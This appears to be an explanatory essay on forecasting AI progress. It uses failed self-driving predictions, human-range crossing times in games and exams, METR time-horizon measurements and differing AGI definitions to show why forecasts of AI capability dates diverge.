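All five missed their dates. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive. Its partner Argo AI then said that the 2021 car would work only in part of a city and wouldn't be for sale, according to Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*. Even that smaller plan failed. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo in October 2022 and turned to systems that need more help from a driver, as The Conversation's *We were told we'd be riding in self-driving cars by now* reports.

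Tesla's Elon Musk kept making new promises about self-driving. According to Business Insider, in 2019 he was "certain" that Teslas would drive without human help in a variety of conditions by the start of 2020, and he expected owners to be able to sleep at the wheel by the end of 2020.

These examples overstate how wrong everyone was, because they come from journalists looking back at failed promises. The companies also had customers and investors to impress. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached, partly to counter such claims, including the idea that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*).

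AI researchers gave later dates than the companies did. TechHQ's *Man v. machine* describes a survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, that asked more than 1,600 experts when AI would do various tasks better and more cheaply than people. Only 352 replied. Their median date for driving a truck was 2027, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Crash rates alone won't show whether it was right, because a safe driverless truck that costs more than a human driver wouldn't count.

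The accuracy of a driving forecast can depend on its wording. A 2015 forecast that the public would be able to hail a driverless taxi somewhere by the end of 2020 was right, because Waymo opened such a service near Phoenix in October of that year. But it was wrong to predict that people would be able to buy a car that drives itself anywhere, which they still couldn't do in 2026.

### Exam forecasts before GPT-4

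The few forecasts of AI exam results made before GPT-4 were mostly too low. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of the best AI scores a year later. On a set of competition maths problems, the forecasters expected 12.7%, and the best model got 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, including professional law, they expected 57.1%, and the best model got 67.5%.

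Bommarito and Katz did better in December 2022, when they expected a language model to pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam soon. But they only had to predict the next step from GPT-3.5's recent results on it. Simon and Newell had a much harder task, because they were predicting from programs that hardly played chess.

### How long does it take to go from beginner to best?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a system that can match a weak human may be close to beating the best one. An average person's brain is almost the same as Einstein's, while a mouse's is enormously different from both. If AI development follows that scale, a machine might take decades to reach ordinary human ability and then pass Einstein almost immediately.

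The research project AI Impacts compared this idea with what happened on particular tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Good amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Better than the top player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
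| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Untrained player, 1998 | High professional, about 2019 | About 21 years |
| Naming objects in photos | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The chess dates are approximate. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Its end date is 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 on a Swedish computer list and Kasparov was rated 2851 on the human one. Those are separate rating pools, so the crossover could have come somewhat earlier or later. Ending with Deep Blue's match instead would give 40 years. The Go estimate comes from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), the draughts dates from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, and the StarCraft figure from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human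 range in StarCraft* (2020).

AI crossed the human range for labeling photos quickly, partly because the human baseline was weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people as its untrained group and the better of two annotators, who made errors on 5.1% of the images, as its trained standard. Nobody trains for years to name objects in photos. If people did, the human range would probably be wider and AI would have taken longer to cross it.

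Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs took around ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it at detecting this eye disease. But the dates Johnson gives, 1996 and 2016, are 20 years apart.

AI crossed much of the human range far faster on the bar exam than in board games. On Martínez's estimate of first-time candidates' scores, ChatGPT's 213 points would put it at about the 2nd percentile, while GPT-4 reached the 62nd. OpenAI released the two less than four months apart. This fits Yudkowsky's picture better than the board games do, but it comes from one exam, and GPT-4 took longer to develop than the gap between the two releases.

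AI Impacts cautions that we can't infer from the similarity of human brains how much work it takes to get AI from the level of an average player to that of a champion. A random fault can make a brain or a machine much worse, even if the ability it removes was hard to build. AI Impacts also notes that its best-documented examples are board games, and that the time AI took to cross the human range in the past would be less informative if AI began to improve itself.

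### Why driving was a hard case

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* considers why AI can take so long to cross the range of human ability. One possible explanation is that the brain isn't built for chess. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer locked so that a child can only play Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build a very slow one out of blocks in the game. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, so a machine could beat a weak player without coming close to the brain's full power.

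But this doesn't explain driving, which relies on seeing and moving, as brains evolved to do. Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. He suggested that they were superhuman at some parts of the task, such as reacting quickly, and subhuman at others, such as dealing with ice or an animal in the road. Their overall performance could then fall within the human range even if none of their separate skills did.

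The evidence since then fits that suggestion well. Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets but have driven into closed freeway lanes. Alexander was still surprised that such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out near human level. One of his readers suggested that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance. That could explain part of the pattern, but not why chess programs took decades to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

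An AI system with uneven skills has no single date at which it becomes "human-level". For example, a forecaster who extrapolates a self-driving car's average performance could correctly predict when its crash rate will match that of human drivers and still be wrong about when it will cope with roadworks.

### Time horizons beyond software

METR's *50% time horizon*, t₅₀, is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but nearly all the tasks involved software or research.

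METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks. It assumed that the chance of success on a task follows a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. METR added a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For some benchmarks only an overall score was available, so METR assumed that β was 0.6, its average on the software tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

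| Domain, 2025 | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

These rates lead to very different forecasts. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. METR considers its results for individual benchmarks noisy, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Still, someone who used the software trend to predict Tesla's progress would have greatly overestimated it.

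METR had to treat driving differently because it had no set of driving tasks with success rates. It started with reports from Tesla owners of how far their cars went before a person took over, and assumed average speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If people took over once every 100 city miles on average, that would be once every 200 minutes. With a constant risk of failure, the car would have a 50% chance of lasting

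200 × ln 2 ≈ 139 minutes.

The data could overstate the system's ability if Tesla owners use it mainly where they expect it to work, or understate it if they take over when the car would have managed. METR was more concerned that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but didn't publish the data needed to include it.

A driverless car could have a longer horizon than a human driver or a much shorter one, depending on what counts as a failure. If only crashes serious enough for a person to report count, the IIHS study implies a horizon of about 21,700 hours for Waymo at 25 mph, compared with about 6,800 for human drivers. If every request for remote help also counted, Waymo's horizon would probably be far shorter.

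METR's update to its software results, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), again found that time horizons doubled about every seven months over the whole period, though progress had been faster since 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### When a software trend doesn't carry over

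The software trend may not apply elsewhere, partly because longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long, and still answered 67.4% correctly when the videos were 30 to 60 minutes long. A question about an hour of film may depend on only a few moments in it. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison. The price of freelance coding jobs was also a poor predictor of how difficult they were for OpenAI's o1.

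Benchmarks also tend to contain tasks that are cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to train for than most real work. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the US are management and nursing, and that its benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. Kwa, West and colleagues found that even in software, models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. An eight-hour horizon is closer to eight hours of work by a new contractor than by an employee who knows the company.

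Many jobs require far more than 50% reliability. With β at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has an 80% chance of completing a 20-minute task, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. The 20-minute figure agrees with Kwa, West and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The 30-second figure is an extrapolation from the curve, and rare errors may follow a different pattern.

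It isn't clear whether weak areas will catch up. In 2025, METR found that computer use was about two years behind the intellectual tasks but improving at a similar rate. It had too few examples of areas with short horizons to know whether that rate was typical of them. A forecaster who assumes a weak area will catch up needs evidence from that area.

### Why definitions move dates

Suppose a definition of general AI requires ten tasks, and each has an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by 2035. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI can do all ten is

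0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Suppose general AI requires the ability to do ten tasks, and each has an 80% chance of being possible for AI by a given year. The chance that all ten are possible by then is about 11% if the tasks are independent, but 80% if one breakthrough would make them all possible. Forecasters could therefore agree about every task and still give very different dates for general AI, because they disagree about how closely the tasks are linked.

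The truth probably lies between these cases. Suppose there is a 70% chance that progress will be fast, giving each task a 95% chance of success, and a 30% chance that it will be slow, giving each a 45% chance. Each task still has an 80% chance of success overall. If the tasks are otherwise independent, the chance of success on all ten is about 42%. Adding another required task can delay the forecast date but can't bring it forward.

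Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus show the difference. For "weakly general AI", one system has to pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on the maths section of the SAT college admission test, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The stronger question requires one system to pass a longer and harder conversation test, answer questions across many subjects, solve coding problems, and assemble a complicated model car. In Metaculus's July 2026 list, the forecast dates were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

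The four-year gap may partly reflect different people answering the two questions, as well as the different definitions. One unusual requirement, such as the video game, can delay the forecast date for a whole question, so the earlier date doesn't mean that language models are bad at exams. GPT-4 already scored around the 89th percentile on SAT maths in 2023.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more demanding standard, under which AGI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts surveyed gave a median date of 2050, and the "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. If the experts are treated as one forecaster, they gave AGI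 about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Reporting 2050 as their expected date without mentioning the assumption would overstate their confidence.

An "automated coder" needs a much narrower range of abilities. The AI Futures Project uses the term for an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Such a system could arrive while AI still does poorly in law or chess. None of these four definitions requires the AI to drive a car, so another Waymo recall would be little reason to change any of the forecast dates.

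### The slowest task, or faster AI research?

If a forecast requires AI to do every task, it can't come true until AI can do the last one. METR similarly says that the timing of automating AI research or the economy will probably depend on the last skills to be automated. The driving record supports this view. Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, told Autocar that the industry could get 80% of the way very quickly, but that a car that drove itself had to avoid accidents altogether.

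The opposing view is that some abilities help to produce others. An AI very good at AI research could work on its own weaknesses, so progress on today's slowest task might speed up. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes comparing such claims by writing down how much further improvement each investment in intelligence would bring. Past progress could then be evidence against a particular claim.

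Faster research wouldn't speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose a driving improvement takes ten months, six for analysis and coding and four for road tests. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the whole project would take

0.6 + 4 = 4.6 months,

so it would be only about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant analysis and coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Better simulations or more test cars could shorten the road tests too.

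The case for a general speed-up is strongest for tasks that AI can practise and check on a computer, and weaker for driving and for legal work that depends on clients. An automated coder could therefore arrive well before an AI that can do every job. Its arrival would be a good reason to bring forward forecasts for the remaining tasks, but by a different amount for each.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) proposes judging driverless cars over the next decade mainly by how often people must intervene. That measure could also help test the speed-up view. If AI research is removing the hardest obstacles in driving, interventions per mile should fall faster than before, including on unfamiliar roads and in bad weather. If companies become much faster at writing software but the intervention rate hardly changes, the slowest-task view will look stronger.
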